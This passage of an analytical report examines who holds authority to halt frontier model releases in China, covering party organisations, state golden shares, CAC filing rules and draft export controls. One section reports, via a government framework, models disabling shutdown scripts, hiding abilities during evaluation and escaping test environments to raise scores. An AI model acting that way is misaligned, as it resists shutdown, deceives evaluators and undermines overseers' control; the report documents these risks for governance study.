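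Wu also has strong reasons to want releases. At the September conference he talked about models of five to ten trillion parameters and Qwen's progress in improving itself. Liu described a run of more than a month in which Qwen3.8-Max built training pipelines, designed experiments and found defects with almost no human participation. DeepSeek's policy treats self-improvement as a loss-of-control risk. Wu and Liu are the two people at Alibaba best placed to stop a model on those grounds, and they presented self-improvement as an achievement. That makes an independent check more valuable, though they might still heed a warning.

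Qwen's managers may change again, so a chart of them should date each name. In late November the Qwen team denied a rumour that its head of post-training, Zhou Hao, had left, and said it would sue the publisher, according to TechNode's *Alibaba denies Qwen post-training chief’s departure, plans lawsuit over rumor* (2026). His post matters here because engineers would usually try to remove a dangerous behaviour during post-training.

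### DeepSeek's plan to list in Shanghai

DeepSeek may soon have to publish comparable documents. It has hired the investment bank CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, a board for technology companies, according to a Reuters report cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026). 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙* reports that the company plans to finish its accounts by the end of December 2026, apply then or in early 2027, and list in 2027. DeepSeek may not be in a hurry, since its second funding round raised nearly twice the initial target, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026).

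A Shanghai prospectus would have to name DeepSeek's actual controller, list its directors and core technical staff, and describe any special shareholder rights. These disclosures should show who manages Ningbo Cheng'en and whether the state fund has a veto. The prospectus might also describe the ethics committee if DeepSeek's lawyers decide that investors need to know who can delay a flagship model.

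The Shanghai Stock Exchange sends applicants written questions and publishes them with the answers, which could reveal more than the prospectus. If an examiner asked who approves the release of model weights, the company's reply would be public. Since 2025 the exchange has let some technology companies go through a confidential preliminary review, which could delay publication of those answers.

Zhipu, which files as Knowledge Atlas Technology, plans to go through the same process. It has proposed issuing shares in Shanghai and changing its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd., so a search under the old name may miss later filings. The share issue needs a special resolution, as well as approval from the exchange and the securities regulator. If it goes ahead, the examiners could ask Zhipu what happens when its ethics committee's prior review finds a model unsafe.

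## Party organisations and state shareholders inside a company

Many Chinese companies contain a Communist Party organisation, and a few have a state shareholder whose 1 percent stake comes with a board seat or a veto. Neither is proof that the party decides what the company releases. A party organisation has far fewer legal powers in a private firm than in a state-owned one, and a special state share in one subsidiary gives no rights over its sister companies.

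### What the rules give a party organisation

Under the party constitution, last amended in October 2022, any workplace with three or more full party members must form a party organisation. The party's regulations on branches explicitly apply this rule to companies and normally limit a branch to 50 members. A company can't found a branch without approval from a higher party organisation. Article 18 of China's Company Law requires the company, whoever owns it, to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisation's activities.

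A party organisation's role depends on who owns the company. In a state-owned firm, the party constitution requires the party committee to lead and to discuss and decide major matters. In a private firm, the party organisation promotes party policy, guides and supervises the company in obeying the law, and leads the trade union.

Article 170 of the Company Law requires the party organisation to study and discuss major business matters, but only in a "state-invested company", which Article 168 defines as one that the state wholly owns or controls. Under the party's regulations for state-owned enterprises, the party committee discusses a major matter before the board or management decides on it.

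The government can require the managers of a state-owned company to consult the party before they decide, because it acts as the company's shareholder. A private company has other owners, and the law leaves its business plans to the board, which appoints the general manager. Its party organisation can ask to discuss a model release beforehand, but the Company Law does not oblige the managers to agree.

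On paper, the trade union has a stronger claim to be consulted than the party organisation, because Article 17 requires every company to hear its union's opinion before deciding major operational questions. The party organisation leads the union, so it can be heard indirectly through the union. But managers can still publish a model's weights after hearing the union's objections.

DeepSeek is clearly private, since Liang Wenfeng owns most of it. Zhipu is probably private too, because its largest known block of shares belongs to a group that includes its chief executive and a founder. Alibaba's listed parent is a Cayman Islands company, so the Company Law applies to the group's Chinese subsidiaries but not to the parent.

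Some of DeepSeek's investors are state-owned, however. Judging by 杨 (Yang)'s list of contributions and the price Tencent reportedly paid, China Mobile invested about 8 billion yuan and China Telecom about 3 billion. The party committees of both companies may well have discussed investments of that size beforehand, but neither company has a vote at DeepSeek.

### What would count as halt authority

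A party branch in a private company shows that the company has party members and that a higher party organisation approved the branch, but not that anyone consults the branch about models or that its members see safety tests. The branch regulations call for a full members' meeting about once a quarter, which is too infrequent for decisions that must be made in the few days between a test result and a model's upload.

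One kind of stronger evidence would be a clause in the company's articles of association (its charter) that requires managers or directors to discuss major decisions with the party organisation first. The articles bind the company, its directors and its senior managers, so a private company can use them to give the party organisation a right to be consulted that the law doesn't provide.

Even with such a clause, the company may not regard a model release as a major decision, and a duty to discuss a decision does not require the company to obtain consent. The clause is also hard to enforce. A shareholder can ask a court to annul a board resolution that violates the articles, usually within 60 days, but the party committee is not a shareholder and so cannot bring this claim. A court also cannot recall weights that have already been downloaded. If an executive approved the release without a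 board resolution, there would be no resolution to annul.

The second kind of evidence is that a company's party secretary is also a senior executive. A secretary who heads a model team could probably delay a release, but her job as team head already lets her do that. Her party post might make colleagues more reluctant to overrule her, which would add to her effective authority without appearing in any policy. If she runs the personnel department instead, the inference that she has authority over safety decisions is much weaker.

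The third is a dated account of an intervention, identifying the model, the party body's instruction and the company's response. This would be the best evidence of effective authority because it would show that people obeyed. Companies and party bodies both have reasons to keep such an episode quiet, so a lack of published cases proves little.

The existence of a branch alone meets none of these tests, but some critics count it as evidence of control. In a letter published by Rick Scott's Senate office, American lawmakers asked the US securities regulator to act against a list of Chinese companies. The letter refers to "hidden Party control mechanisms", and its table has a column for party branches, with ticks for the lidar maker Hesai, the online lender Qifu and Tencent Music. A tick doesn't show whether a company has a branch that organises study sessions or a committee that reviews its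 plans.

A party branch could still affect a release without having halt authority. The branch answers to a party organisation outside the company, so a worried tester who belongs to it can raise her concern without going through her managers. An official who hears her warning might then call the company or alert a regulator. In the control loop, the branch would be carrying feedback, and someone else would have to order the halt.

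### How often private firms give the party a say

Charter clauses are easier to study than conversations in a branch meeting. In 2015 the party began requiring state-owned firms to write its role into their charters. Lin and Milhaupt (2021), in *Party Building or Noisy Signaling*, searched for these clauses in the disclosures of 3,446 non-financial companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen from 2015 to 2018. The requirement didn't apply to private firms, so their behaviour is especially informative.

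About 90 percent of the state-owned firms and almost 6 percent of the private firms adopted at least one party clause. Lin and Milhaupt coded each charter against ten model clauses, which range from citing the party constitution to providing for a full-time deputy party secretary. The last column below restates their results for the 145 private adopters as shares of the roughly 2,440 private firms in the sample.

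| Clause | State-owned adopters | Private adopters | All private firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a party committee | 99.7% | 98.6% | 5.9% |
| Board consults the party committee first | 74.4% | 36.6% | 2.2% |
| Management consults the party committee first | 41.4% | 13.8% | 0.8% |
| Party can nominate directors and managers | 65.9% | 22.8% | 1.4% |
| Chairman is also party secretary | 34.3% | 4.8% | 0.3% |

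The clause on management is the most relevant to model releases, since managers probably make most release decisions. Only about 20 private firms had it, as did fewer than half of the state-owned firms that adopted party clauses. Lin and Milhaupt suggest that party members may lack the specialist knowledge for day-to-day business decisions. Evaluating a model's hacking ability seems to require such knowledge.

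These rates are a rough guide at best for AI developers in 2026. DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba were not in the sample, which covered only companies listed on the mainland. In December 2019, a year after the data end, the party and the government first called on private firms to set up party committees, so the clauses may be more common now. But information technology had one of the lowest adoption rates of any industry, at 16.5 percent of firms of all ownership types, compared with 30.4 percent overall.

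### Levers of control or signals of loyalty?

Party clauses in private firms may be a way for the party to influence business decisions, or companies may adopt them to show loyalty and stay on good terms with officials.

Lin and Milhaupt's results for private firms mostly support the loyalty explanation. Nearly all the private adopters included the symbolic clauses, while most left out those giving the party a role in decisions. Politically connected firms were also more likely to adopt. The study counted a firm as connected if a director or the chief executive had held a government or party post at or above division level, a middle rank in the Chinese bureaucracy. About 64 percent of adopters were connected, compared with 47 percent of the other private firms.

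If the connected firms were giving up real power, their charters should contain more of the intrusive clauses. The evidence for this was weak. Connected adopters were slightly more likely to accept clauses on decision-making, but the effect disappeared when Lin and Milhaupt measured connections by the share of directors who had them.

The evidence on state shareholding supports the control explanation better. Private firms in which the state directly owned more shares adopted more clauses, particularly on appointments. Large private firms also chose much the same clauses as state-owned firms, while small ones kept to the symbolic clauses. This difference by size is a reason for caution about Alibaba, and perhaps about Zhipu and DeepSeek as they grow.

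Officials' reaction to one lost vote in the state sector also suggests that the clauses matter. In January 2017 the shareholders of Tianjin Real Estate Development failed to give a party amendment the two-thirds majority it needed. Officials then temporarily suspended such votes at firms where the state held less than two thirds of the shares. The company tried again in May, and the amendment passed almost unanimously.

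*Foreign Political Interference in the Governance of Listed Companies* (Chen and Lin, 2021) also describes party building as an attempt to strengthen control over listed companies. Such attempts can still produce little control, particularly in private firms that choose the weakest clauses.

Loyalty better explains why most private firms in the study adopted party clauses in their charters. But a clause adopted as a gesture stays in the charter, and a future party secretary could try to use it. Charter texts also can't show what happens when a party committee objects. A finding that a board must consult the committee would be "stated in a document", but whether the committee could stop a particular release would remain unknown.

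### Where to look for a party organisation

Evidence of party organisations is scattered, and most of it is in Chinese. A search should start with the company's full registered name, because searching by brand name will miss notices about its subsidiaries.

| Place to look | Useful search terms | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Articles of association | 党组织 (party organisation), 党委 (party committee), 研究讨论 (study and discuss) | A formal right to discuss decisions |
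| The company's party-building page | 党建 (party building), 书记 (secretary) | Existence, secretary and activities |
| News from district or industrial-park party bodies | Company name with 党支部 (party branch) or 成立 (founded) | Founding date and the higher party organisation |
| Award lists | 先进基层党组织 (advanced grassroots party organisation) | Existence in a given year |
| Job advertisements | 党建专员 (party-building officer), 党务 (party affairs) | That the company employs staff for party work |
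| Executives' biographies | 党委书记 (party committee secretary) | Whether an executive also holds a party post |

The type of Party organisation roughly indicates its size, because state-owned firms generally set up a committee (党委) instead of a branch (党支部) once they have 100 Party members. A headline about a new "committee" at a private developer would therefore suggest a fairly large Party organisation, but it wouldn't be evidence of the committee's powers.

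Local party news can show that a company has a party branch, but the coverage tends to be flattering. An article about a branch "leading innovation" at an AI company may be about no more than a lunchtime talk. A report that the branch discussed a release plan before management approved it would be much more useful, especially if it gave a date and named the model.

Party posts listed in biographies also need careful reading. Zhipu grew out of Tsinghua University, so one of its scientists could hold a party post at the university and none at the company. In a comment letter to the US securities regulator, Lin and Milhaupt described appointing the same person to executive and party committee posts as formal party policy, and discussed disclosing such appointments. US rules have since required some Chinese companies to state in their annual reports whether any director is a party official and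 whether their articles contain party charter text. Alibaba was on the regulator's list in 2022, so its reports from that period are worth checking.

### Party organisations at the three companies

A few simple web searches found no party branch at DeepSeek, but that is weak evidence that none exists, and the three-member rule makes one quite likely. The party has about 100 million members, or roughly 9 percent of Chinese adults. If the 46 people on the social insurance rolls of DeepSeek's main company were members at that rate, the chance of at least three would be about 80 percent. For the whole workforce of about 300, it would be close to certain.

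This estimate is crude. DeepSeek's staff are probably younger and more educated than average, which affects the party membership rate in opposite directions, and some members may still belong to a branch elsewhere. The estimate suggests that DeepSeek should have a party organisation, but it is not known whether one exists, who its secretary is, how large it is or what it does.

Reports of DeepSeek's "party links" don't fill this gap. Radio Free Asia (2025) reported strong connections between the company and the party, citing a state listing of a High-Flyer partnership. The Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* describes official recognition: the Ministry of Science and Technology named a High-Flyer company a "high-tech enterprise" in 2020 and 2023, DeepSeek's Beijing company was one of 30 main drafters of a national data security standard, and Liang appeared before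 the State Council, China's cabinet.

These facts show that officials valued the company. Helping to draft a standard could give DeepSeek's staff regular contact with regulators, which might matter in a crisis. None of this evidence identifies a party secretary or establishes a right to discuss releases.

Alibaba has had a party committee for well over a decade, and in 2018 the *People's Daily* identified its co-founder Jack Ma as a party member. Ma's membership doesn't meet any of the tests for halt authority. More useful facts would be who the committee's current secretary is, whether that person has a senior post in Token Foundry, the unit that builds Qwen, and whether the unit has its own party branch. A committee at group level might have nothing to do with Qwen's release schedule.

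Zhipu employs enough people that the three-member rule very probably applies to it too. The name of its party secretary, if it has one, and the size of its party organisation still need to be established. Its articles of association are the best place to start, because they are public and could settle whether the party has a formal right to discuss decisions.

| Company | Party organisation | Prior-discussion right by law | Halt authority of the party organisation |
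|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Likely under the three-member rule; none found in simple searches | No | Unknown |
| Zhipu | Likely under the three-member rule | No, unless the state controls it | Unknown |
| Alibaba | Party committee in the group | No for the parent; subsidiaries need checking one by one | Unknown |

### Special state shares

A state shareholder can gain influence without a party organisation. Special management shares (特殊管理股), usually called golden shares, typically amount to about 1 percent of a company. They give the government-backed buyer a board seat, a veto over key business decisions, or both, according to a news report carried by Sawt Beirut.

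According to Sayari (2026), a corporate data company, such a stake could let a media company raise private and foreign money while the government kept some influence over it. The shares became a more important tool as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent gained power over content and data.

Under the Company Law, each director has one vote, however many shares the investor behind them owns. A 1 percent shareholder with one seat on a board of three therefore has a third of the votes, but the other two directors can still pass a resolution. With a veto, the same shareholder could block it. A board seat matters to a model release only if the release goes to the board, and a veto matters only if it covers that decision.

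In September 2022, an investment vehicle of the state-owned Zhejiang Media Group took 1 percent of Youku Film and Television, part of Alibaba's video business. The group put Jin Jun, the general manager of one of its subsidiaries, on the unit's board.

In the other case, a fund set up by China's internet regulator bought 1 percent of Guangzhou Lujiao, an Alibaba unit whose registered focus is "research and experimentation", according to the Inquirer's *China acquires 'golden shares' in two Alibaba units*. The reported purpose was to tighten control over content at Youku and the web browser UCWeb, but the registered focus could easily mislead someone looking for control over AI into thinking the unit is a laboratory.

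Sayari calls the same company Guangzhou Antler, because *lujiao* means "antler", so a reader could count one stake twice. The unit also gained a director named Zhou Mo (周沫), who shares a name with a mid-level official at the regulator. This suggests that the regulator appointed one of its own staff but doesn't prove it, since many people in China share a name.

Neither case shows that the state holds a special share in the company that develops Qwen. Rights in Youku's film unit don't extend to a sister company, even though Alibaba controls both. If a unit with a state-appointed director ran an app that used a Qwen model, the director might be able to object to the app, but the Qwen team could still publish the model's weights. To check Qwen, a researcher would need to identify the companies that employ the team and look for a small state shareholder and a new director who arrived at about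 the same time.

ByteDance, which develops the Doubao models, comes closer to being a model developer with a golden share. Reuters reported in 2021 that a state-backed entity had taken 1 percent of the group's main Beijing subsidiary and one of its three board seats. But that subsidiary held licences for ByteDance's news and video services, so the stake doesn't establish that the state-appointed director sees Doubao's safety tests or votes on its releases.

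Ordinary state investment is more common and easier to trace. WireScreen (2026), another corporate data company, traced 18.1 percent of Moonshot's Chinese operating company to government bodies. That stake is many times larger than a typical golden share, but it may carry no special rights.

If DeepSeek lists in Shanghai, its prospectus must include its articles of association, which would show whether the national AI fund's shares carry extra votes. The Company Law bars a company from issuing such shares once it has gone public, but it can keep any it issued earlier. A veto in a private agreement could be harder to find, unless DeepSeek has to disclose the agreement or end it before listing.

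## The government's power to block or withdraw a release

The Chinese government can keep a chatbot off the market and can order its operator to suspend it. The government's legal power over a model's weights is much less clear, because the rules govern online services, and weights that people run on their own machines aren't obviously a service.

### How a service gets its filing

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the Chinese public are exempt, so the Measures don't cover a coding agent that Alibaba uses only internally.

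Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing from services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice this includes any general-purpose public chatbot. The algorithm rules let a company file up to ten working days after launch. The check before launch comes from the way the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the security assessment. It usually works like this:

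1. The company tests its model against a national standard and writes a security assessment report.
2. It sends the report to the CAC's office in its province, with its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. The provincial office reads the documents, tries out the model and can ask for changes.
4. The national CAC reviews the application. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.

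An app that only calls a model with an existing filing can go through a lighter registration (登记) with the provincial office.

The CAC had counted 302 filed services by the end of 2024 and more than 700 a year later. Its list names services and companies but omits refused and abandoned applications, so outsiders can't tell how often the regulator has stopped a launch.

### What the regulator tests

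The tests follow the *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document from February 2024 that has since become a national standard. The 2024 version set these pass marks:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
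| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

"Acceptable" refers to the standard's 31 risks, which mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and people's rights. The 2024 document also included advice for providers to watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for people using models to write malware or make biological weapons. It set no test or pass mark for these dangers. The model in the Friday case could therefore pass even if it were able to break into a corporate network, as long as it answered the political questions correctly.

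The CAC could close this gap without a new law. Compliance Week, a trade publication, argues that extending the assessment from content to capabilities would require only new standards for what triggers a review and what evidence developers must file. A company might then have to disclose a model's advanced cyber abilities and report changes after retraining. That would give the CAC a reason to refuse a dangerous model, although it could still only stop the model from being offered as a service.

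Once a service has launched, the Interim Measures require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report the matter. If the provider breaks the rules, regulators can issue a warning and order corrections. If it refuses to make them or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. Local offices have used this power on small companies. In 2024 the office in Nanchuan, a district of Chongqing, made an AI writing site switch off its text generation for 15 days.

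The state's power to halt hosted services in China is therefore "stated in a document", and regulators have used it. But those cases were about content and missing paperwork, and don't show how the CAC would respond to a flagship model with dangerous abilities.

### The people a company must name

Several Chinese laws require a company to put a named person in charge of some part of security. These people are easy to mistake for the ones with halt authority.

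| Source of the duty | Person | Is the name public? | Powers in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Algorithm safety officer (算法安全责任人) | The regulator gets it; the public entry omits it | None over launches |
| Cybersecurity Law | Cybersecurity officer | No duty to publish | Carries out network protection duties |
| Data Security Law and the network data regulations of 2025 | Data security officer, for companies that handle "important data" | No duty to publish | Can report directly to the authorities |
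| Personal Information Protection Law | Personal information officer, for companies with data on many people | Contact details only; the regulator gets the name | Supervises the handling of personal data |

None of these rules gives an officer a veto over a model launch. The data security officer comes closest, because the 2025 regulations require this person to be a member of the company's management and allow them to report directly to the authorities. An officer who learned that a model was unsafe could therefore call the regulator without asking the chief executive. But this right covers data security, which may not include a model's hacking ability, and the officer would still need someone else to stop the launch.

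The CAC presumably has the name and telephone number of an algorithm safety officer at DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, since all three run public services. The public has less information. A company's privacy policy, for example, often gives only an email address for its personal information officer. It is also unknown whether any of these officers is the "leader responsible" that each company promised to appoint under the AIIA Commitments, though one person could hold all of these posts at a company.

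The duty to name these officers is "stated in a document". Whether any of them can stop a release is unknown, because a company can give its officer more power than the law requires.

### Do downloadable weights need a filing?

The Interim Measures are better read as not requiring a filing from a Chinese laboratory that uploads a model's weights but offers no chatbot, app or API. The Measures regulate services that provide generated content to the public, and weights generate nothing until someone runs them. The definition of a provider explicitly includes companies that offer a model through a programming interface but doesn't mention downloads. The exemption for research and development also supports this reading.

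However, the definition covers programming interfaces "and other means", which a regulator could stretch to include downloads. People in China can also download the weights from ModelScope, Alibaba's model-sharing site, so the laboratory is arguably offering something to the Chinese public. But this reading would also require a university group to file a research model that perhaps fifty people will ever run, and nothing suggests that the CAC wants that.

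The number of models in circulation fits the narrower reading. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, report that Qwen alone has more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, compared with several hundred filed services in China. The comparison is rough because many of those derivatives come from developers abroad. But if every Chinese upload needed a filing, the public list of filed services would probably be much longer.

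At a roundtable convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the legal scholar Chen Bing suggested three tiers of control. Basic open-source technology would need a filing, frontier technology would face a security assessment and export controls, and technology central to national security would mostly stay closed. This suggests that current law does not require a filing for all open weights, because the first tier would be largely redundant if it did.

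The filings by DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba don't clearly show whether releasing weights requires a filing, because they cover the hosted services that each company also runs in China. On the narrower reading of the filing requirement, none of the three needs a separate filing for weights, even if the weights lack the guardrails that helped the hosted version pass.

A filing can still affect open releases indirectly. The 2024 technical document told Chinese companies that build a service on someone else's model to choose one with a filing, so a developer that wants Chinese business customers has a reason to get one. The CAC also has leverage over any company that will need approval for its next chatbot. An official could ask such a company to hold back its weights, and the company might well agree even though no rule required it to. The CAC would then have effective authority over the release,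 but outsiders would find this very hard to detect.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0

The government has written about the risks of open models in more detail than it has legislated on them. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, prepared the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* under the CAC's guidance. The framework came out on 14 September 2026.

The framework lists two weaknesses of open-source models: people can remove, weaken or bypass their safety mechanisms, and nobody can update or repair every copy. It also criticises closed models, because their developers set the safety rules alone and outsiders struggle to check them. So it doesn't treat keeping weights private as a solution in itself.

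Its passages on loss of control are unusually concrete. TC260 describes models that rewrote or disabled shutdown scripts, models that hid their abilities once they noticed an evaluation, and models that broke out of test environments into real external systems to improve their scores. Concordia AI found the first of these behaviours in DeepSeek's model. The preface also warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively and that its speed and direction may escape human control. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) had found growing concern about loss of control and the misuse of open models in a Chinese standards roadmap the year before.

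The framework's principles call for separate duties for model developers, service providers and users, and a chapter of guidelines covers research and development. The distinction between developers and service providers matters for open weights because the Interim Measures put most of their duties on the service provider, and someone who only publishes weights may not be one. But the principles allocate responsibility only between organisations, not among a founder, a safety officer and an ethics committee within one company.

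The framework doesn't bind anyone. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), calls it a benchmark that regulators may follow when they supervise AI products. As Singer points out about the AIIA Commitments, though, voluntary guidance in China sometimes turns into rules. A safety officer could cite the framework to argue for delaying a release, but her managers wouldn't break the law by ignoring her.

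### The 2026 debate over open models

In the summer of 2026, it looked as if the government might restrict open releases directly. Chinese authorities had spent the past month discussing limits on overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to Potkin's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report of 7 July based on three unnamed people. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai took part, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) also reported. The Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which covered open and closed models. The limits might apply only to future models or never take effect, according to ChinaTechNews' *China Could Restrict Global Access to Alibaba and ByteDance AI Models* (2026).

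Some analysts expected the government to restrict model releases. Mark Witzke, a scholar of technology policy, told Shen (2026) of the *South China Morning Post* that China might decide that models with serious cyber and biological risks are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie took the opposite view within days. In an internal memo that Bloomberg reviewed, he wrote that frontier AI should stay broadly accessible, and that safety comes from participation, sharing and oversight rather than technological barriers (Popa 2026, *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI*). If Tang has effective authority to halt a release at Zhipu, the memo suggests that he would rarely use it to stop an open-weight release. It doesn't show how he would respond to a specific bad test result.

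On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. The day before, the start-up Moonshot had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). But Xi also called for better safeguards against loss of control, and Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reads the speech as leaving the balance between openness and control undecided.

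Then, on 16 October, China's commerce ministry (商务部, 2026) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. The banned group would include AI that generates and mutates malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities would be restricted, so exporting it would require a licence.

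The draft is lenient towards open source. A ministry spokesperson explained in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) how it would treat different ways of offering a model abroad:

| Way of offering the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Technology already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |
| Open-sourcing AI technology | Automatic licence or similar, in most cases granted as soon as the company reports |
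| Access through an API, website or app | Outside the controls on large models |
| Installing a restricted model on systems abroad | An export; an automatic licence is possible for lower-risk cases, such as the company's own overseas cloud |

This is almost the reverse of what the July reports suggested. Foreigners could still use restricted models through an API, and companies could still publish weights with little delay. The ministries had consulted major companies beforehand, according to 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). This consultation may help explain the result.

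But the exemption covers only technology "already" in the public domain, so a model's first open release could count as an export if the model contains a listed technology. The company would have to report to the state before the upload. The licence would be close to a formality for a restricted technology, but none should be available for a banned one, because Chinese law forbids the export altogether. A model that is very good at writing malware might fall into the banned group, although the draft may be aimed at tools built for that purpose, not general models that can do it.

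Since 16 October, and until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies have had a weaker duty to register with the commerce ministry before they export a listed technology. The duty covers licensing Chinese technology for use abroad. It arguably also covers publishing weights under the MIT licence, which gives everyone in the world permission to use them. But the registration form has fields for the recipient, the destination and the expected price, and a company can't fill in any of them for an anonymous free download. It is unknown whether developers register their open releases.

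Registration also differs from approval because the notice contains no procedure for refusing. It alerts the ministry to a coming export, which would give officials time to intervene by other means. Public comments closed on 15 November, so anyone checking a release after that date would need to confirm which version of the catalogue applies.

The draft is lenient toward open source, so it is unlikely to be why Alibaba decided a few weeks later to keep Qwen4-Max closed. Webster thought business reasons best explained why an earlier Qwen model was closed.

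### Approval, indifference or no review?

Webster argues that the Chinese state can certainly stop companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means". Since DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 all came out with open weights, he concludes that officials did not see their release as an unacceptable risk.

He gives several reasons why they might have been comfortable. Open models win users, goodwill and investment for China, and they put pressure on American companies' prices. Dissidents could not easily use them to reach many people on a heavily monitored internet. Chinese models were also about six months behind the leading American ones, so officials could expect new dangers to appear in the United States first. An engineer at Zhipu made a related argument to Cheung and Wang, saying that few people have the computing power to run the largest models at a threatening scale,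 and that the one country with enough of it already has better models.

The argument is plausible, but it assumes that officials considered each model before its release. If they did not consider a model, they could not have judged its risk acceptable or unacceptable.

Suppose officials examine a model before release with probability *r* and, if they find it unacceptable, stop it with probability *s*. A model they would find unacceptable is then released with probability 1 − *rs*, while an acceptable one is always released without an order. To take invented numbers, if *r* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.8, an unacceptable model is released 76 percent of the time. The absence of an order is then only weak evidence that officials would find the model acceptable, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 to 1. If both probabilities are 0.9, an unacceptable model is released 19 percent of the time, and the ratio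 is more than 5 to 1.

Officials are more likely to have looked at some of the three models than others. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and uploaded the full weights on 27 July. Within a day of the launch, the model had topped a well-known coding leaderboard, and the commerce ministry was already discussing limits on such models. Officials could hardly have missed Kimi K3, and they had 11 days to act before Moonshot uploaded the weights.

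The case of GLM-5.2 is similar. Zhipu announced on 15 June that it would publish the weights, and they were available by 12 July. The ministry held talks with Zhipu in the month before 7 July, at about the time of the release. There is no comparable evidence that officials were in contact with DeepSeek before it released V4, so the lack of an order is weaker evidence in that case.

Even for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, officials could have known about the models without reviewing their safety. The reported talks were about overseas access and the theft of technology. Officials might have read benchmark scores without seeing a test of either model's hacking ability. An American and British government analysis, which Webster cites, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. It also rated the cyber abilities of recent Chinese models well below those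 of the best American ones. A Chinese reviewer with the same results could reasonably have allowed the release, but there is no public sign that such a reviewer existed.

Indifference is the least convincing explanation, because within four months the government called in the leading developers, published a framework on the weaknesses of open models and drafted export rules for them. Saying that it approved the releases goes too far, because Xi's support for open source was general and no known document clears any of the three models for download. The filing of a hosted chatbot doesn't amount to such clearance.

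The remaining explanation is that officials tolerated the releases. They knew that companies were publishing the weights of powerful models, had ways to object, and let it continue. This is "inferred from documents" for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, and is a weaker inference from general policy for DeepSeek V4. For all three, it is unknown whether anyone in government reviewed the model's safety before release.

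The government could also have issued an order that never became public. If an official had privately asked Moonshot to remove an ability from Kimi K3 before the upload, outsiders would have seen only a normal release. Webster also cautions that asking why Beijing has not banned open weights presupposes a reason to expect that it would.

The export rules may eventually produce better evidence. If the final catalogue keeps the automatic licence for open-sourcing, a licence dated before an upload would prove that the company had notified the state in time, but not that anyone at the ministry had read the filing.

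## Using state media as evidence

Most public evidence of contact between Chinese officials and AI companies comes from media that the state or the party controls. These reports are good evidence that a meeting took place or that officials hold a certain position. They rarely cover how a company decides on a release, and even an accurate report may omit the detail that would show who holds halt authority.

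### Which outlets to trust for what

| Outlets | Who controls them | What they can show best | What they may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua, People's Daily | The central government; the party's Central Committee | Official positions, and who attended a meeting | Disagreement among officials, and anything still undecided |
| China Daily, Global Times | The party's propaganda department; People's Daily | What officials want foreigners to hear | Criticism that would look bad abroad |
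| City and financial outlets | Mostly local party committees and state-owned media groups | Company facts such as shareholders and appointments | The role of local officials, and sometimes where a fact came from |

The table's order applies only to official positions. If Xinhua reports that the government supports open source, no other outlet's report is better evidence of that position. But Xinhua has no special insight into who can stop an upload at DeepSeek, and a business reporter who talks to the company's staff might know more.

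Companies can also own all or part of an outlet. Alibaba bought about 30 percent of the Shanghai business outlet Yicai in 2015 and acquired the *South China Morning Post* the next year, so a claim in either about Alibaba's releases needs a second source.

A report's Chinese and English versions can also differ. In a Chinese article for Yicai about DeepSeek's risk policy, 刘 (Liu) compared the company with OpenAI and Anthropic and ended by doubting whether developers would enforce their own promises. Yicai Global's English version, under the same reporter's name, contains neither passage. An editor may have left them out just to shorten the article.

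The English version also calls DeepSeek's ethics committee "newly established". The Chinese article reports only that DeepSeek has set one up, and 程 (Cheng) describes the policy as the first disclosure of a committee that already existed. The committee's founding date is unknown. If it is older than the policy, it could have reviewed earlier models such as DeepSeek V4, a possibility that a reader who relied on the English article would wrongly rule out.

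### Research on what gets published

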